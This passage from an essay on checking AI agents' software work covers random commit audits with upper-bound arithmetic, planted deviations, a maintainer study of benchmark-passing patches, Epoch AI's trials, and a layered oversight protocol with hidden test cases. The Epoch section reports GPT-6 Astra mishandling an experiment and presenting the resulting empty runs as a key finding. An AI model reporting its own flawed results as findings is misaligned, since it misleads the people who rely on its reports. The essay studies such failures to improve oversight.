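People can look for deviations directly by examining a random sample of the work. Suppose a project has 6,502 commits, nearly as many as the Bun port, and a reviewer examines 300 of them and finds no deviation. If a share p of all the commits deviate, the chance of finding none in the sample is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is only 5%:

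(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

One per cent of the 6,502 commits is about 65. The number that deviated could be zero, but if it were more than 65, at least 95% of samples of this size would include at least one of them.

After a clean audit, the upper bound is about 3 divided by the sample size. Reducing it from 1% to 0.1% would therefore take a sample of about 3,000 commits, nearly half the project. If the reviewer had found three deviations among the 300 commits, the best estimate would be 1% and the upper bound about 2.6%, or around 170 commits.

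All of this assumes that the reviewer recognises every deviation. For a reviewer who notices only half of them, a clean sample of 300 is worth about as much as a perfect review of 150:

3 ÷ (300 × 0.5) = 2%, or about 130 commits

For one who notices a fifth, the bound is 5%, or about 325 commits.

To estimate how many deviations the reviewer catches, someone can secretly mix known ones into the sample. If the reviewer finds 20 out of 40, the detection rate is about 50%, though with only 40 planted, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two-thirds. If it is a third, the bound rises to 3%, or about 195 commits. The planted deviations also need to be as hard to spot as real ones, a difficulty shared with mutation testing.

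Reviewers also raise false alarms. A reviewer who wrongly flags 2% of sound commits will flag about six in a sample of 300 even if every commit is sound. The person who commissioned the work can correct these errors by checking each flagged commit, but she won't see the deviations the reviewer missed.

Reading all of a million-line project at SmartBear's recommended speed takes 2,000 hours, so reading 300 average commits out of 6,502 would take about 92 hours. That is a lot for the shop but not for a company that would otherwise assign three engineers for a year.

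Commits may not be the best thing to sample, because one bad commit may affect every customer and another none, and damage to a design may be visible only across many commits. The owner could instead draw 300 real orders at random and check where the program would send each parcel. If every address is right, the bound applies to her parcels, which she cares about more than commits. She could still miss a rare problem. If one order in 1,000 is a gift, her sample has a 74% chance of containing no gifts (0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74), so she should pick some gift orders deliberately and report them separately.

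### Expert judgement

An expert can judge things that are hard to turn into a test, such as whether a change fits the program's design. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source Python projects reviewed 296 patches that AI models had written for real issues. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. Without knowing whether a person or a model had written each patch, the maintainers said whether they would merge it or ask for changes.

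The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. For example, if the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate was 50%. Even after this adjustment, they would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Across all tasks, the adjusted acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test pass rate, compared with 35 points without the adjustment.

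Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the issue or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards. People who want humans to understand the code worry about this second group, although poor style is less serious than a program that does the wrong thing.

The low acceptance rate for human patches shows how much the result depends on the judge. The maintainers rated those patches about 90% of the way to mergeable on average, so many rejections were probably over small matters. No two maintainers reviewed the same patch, so the study can't measure how often they would have agreed. The maintainers also couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks.

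METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable code, because the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas people usually revise their patches after a review. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the human patches changed only about 17 lines on average. An earlier METR study used changes of more than 500 lines, but it covered 18 tasks and one model, and its reviewers were METR's own researchers.

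Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tried a broader version of this on its own work. In the first round, six models each attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to building interactive data tools (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received roughly the information a new employee would get and had one attempt without help. The researchers then graded the work against the standards they apply to people.

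Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) still count this as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of that work if an employee had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little space to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported the empty runs as a key finding about the models. Someone who read only the finished report could easily have believed it.

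*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that when Epoch tested six models again in November, none met its standard for employees on any task. The six included the top two models on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The result sounds worse than it is, since Epoch had already dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it. Most of the tasks also weren't software projects. But the first round shows that a model can do most of what an employer asks for and still not complete one job to the employer's satisfaction.

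### Comparing the measures

The measures are based on different people's intent, so they can give conflicting results for the same program even when nobody has made a mistake. For example, a maintainer may reject a patch that the person who reported the bug would accept.

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses | Main cost | Whose intent is the standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count of known faults | Problems people have met in use | Anything nobody has noticed or reported | Sorting and tracing reports | Users who complain |
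| Fidelity on held-out cases | Stated behaviour on new inputs | Wishes missing from the requirement | Writing the cases and keeping them hidden | Whoever wrote the requirement and scoring rules |
| Intent violation rate | Unstated wishes that someone has listed | Wishes nobody thought to list | Writing out the full intent | Whoever made the list |
| Comparison with a reference implementation | Changes from the old program on the inputs tried | Old faults and new wishes | Running both programs on many inputs | The old program's developers, accidents included |
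| Mutation testing | Behaviour that the tests don't protect | Misreadings that the tests share | Many test runs, then reading the survivors | Whoever wrote the tests |
| Random audit | Deviations a reviewer can recognise, with an upper bound | Rare deviations and the reviewer's blind spots | About 92 hours for 300 commits of a million-line project | The reviewer, or the owner if she checks the results |
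| Expert judgement | Design and quality as well as behaviour | Faults that are hard to see by reading | Skilled people's time | The maintainer or employer |

### A protocol for a large project

The owner of a large project could combine several of these methods. Before the agents start, she would write down what she wants, including things she'd normally leave unsaid, and keep part of that list private. Someone who isn't supervising the agents would turn it into held-out test cases, with extra ones for rare situations where a mistake would be serious. For a port, the team would also run mutation testing on the old program and add tests for the most important mutants that survive.

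While the agents work, the team would record each mistake that a test or reviewer catches. It wouldn't give the agents any feedback from the held-out cases.

Once the program passes its visible tests, the team would run the held-out cases, repeating any whose result can vary. If there is an old version, the team would run both versions on a large sample of real inputs and show the owner where their outputs differ. A reviewer would then audit 300 random commits with some known deviations mixed in, and an experienced developer who knows what the owner plans to do next would judge the design.

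The team would report these results side by side, because averaging them would hide the most useful information. For instance, the program might satisfy 96% of the held-out cases for ordinary orders but only half of those for gifts. The audit might find no deviations, but if the reviewer caught only half of the planted ones, up to 2% of the commits could still be wrong. The owner could then reasonably release the program for ordinary orders and handle gifts by hand until the agents had fixed it.

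After the release, the team would keep counting faults and would track how many people used the program and for how long. It would also record the date of each new wish. If the owner starts selling gifts in March, the program she accepted in January was faithful to what she wanted then, so the deleted gift addresses should count against it only from March.
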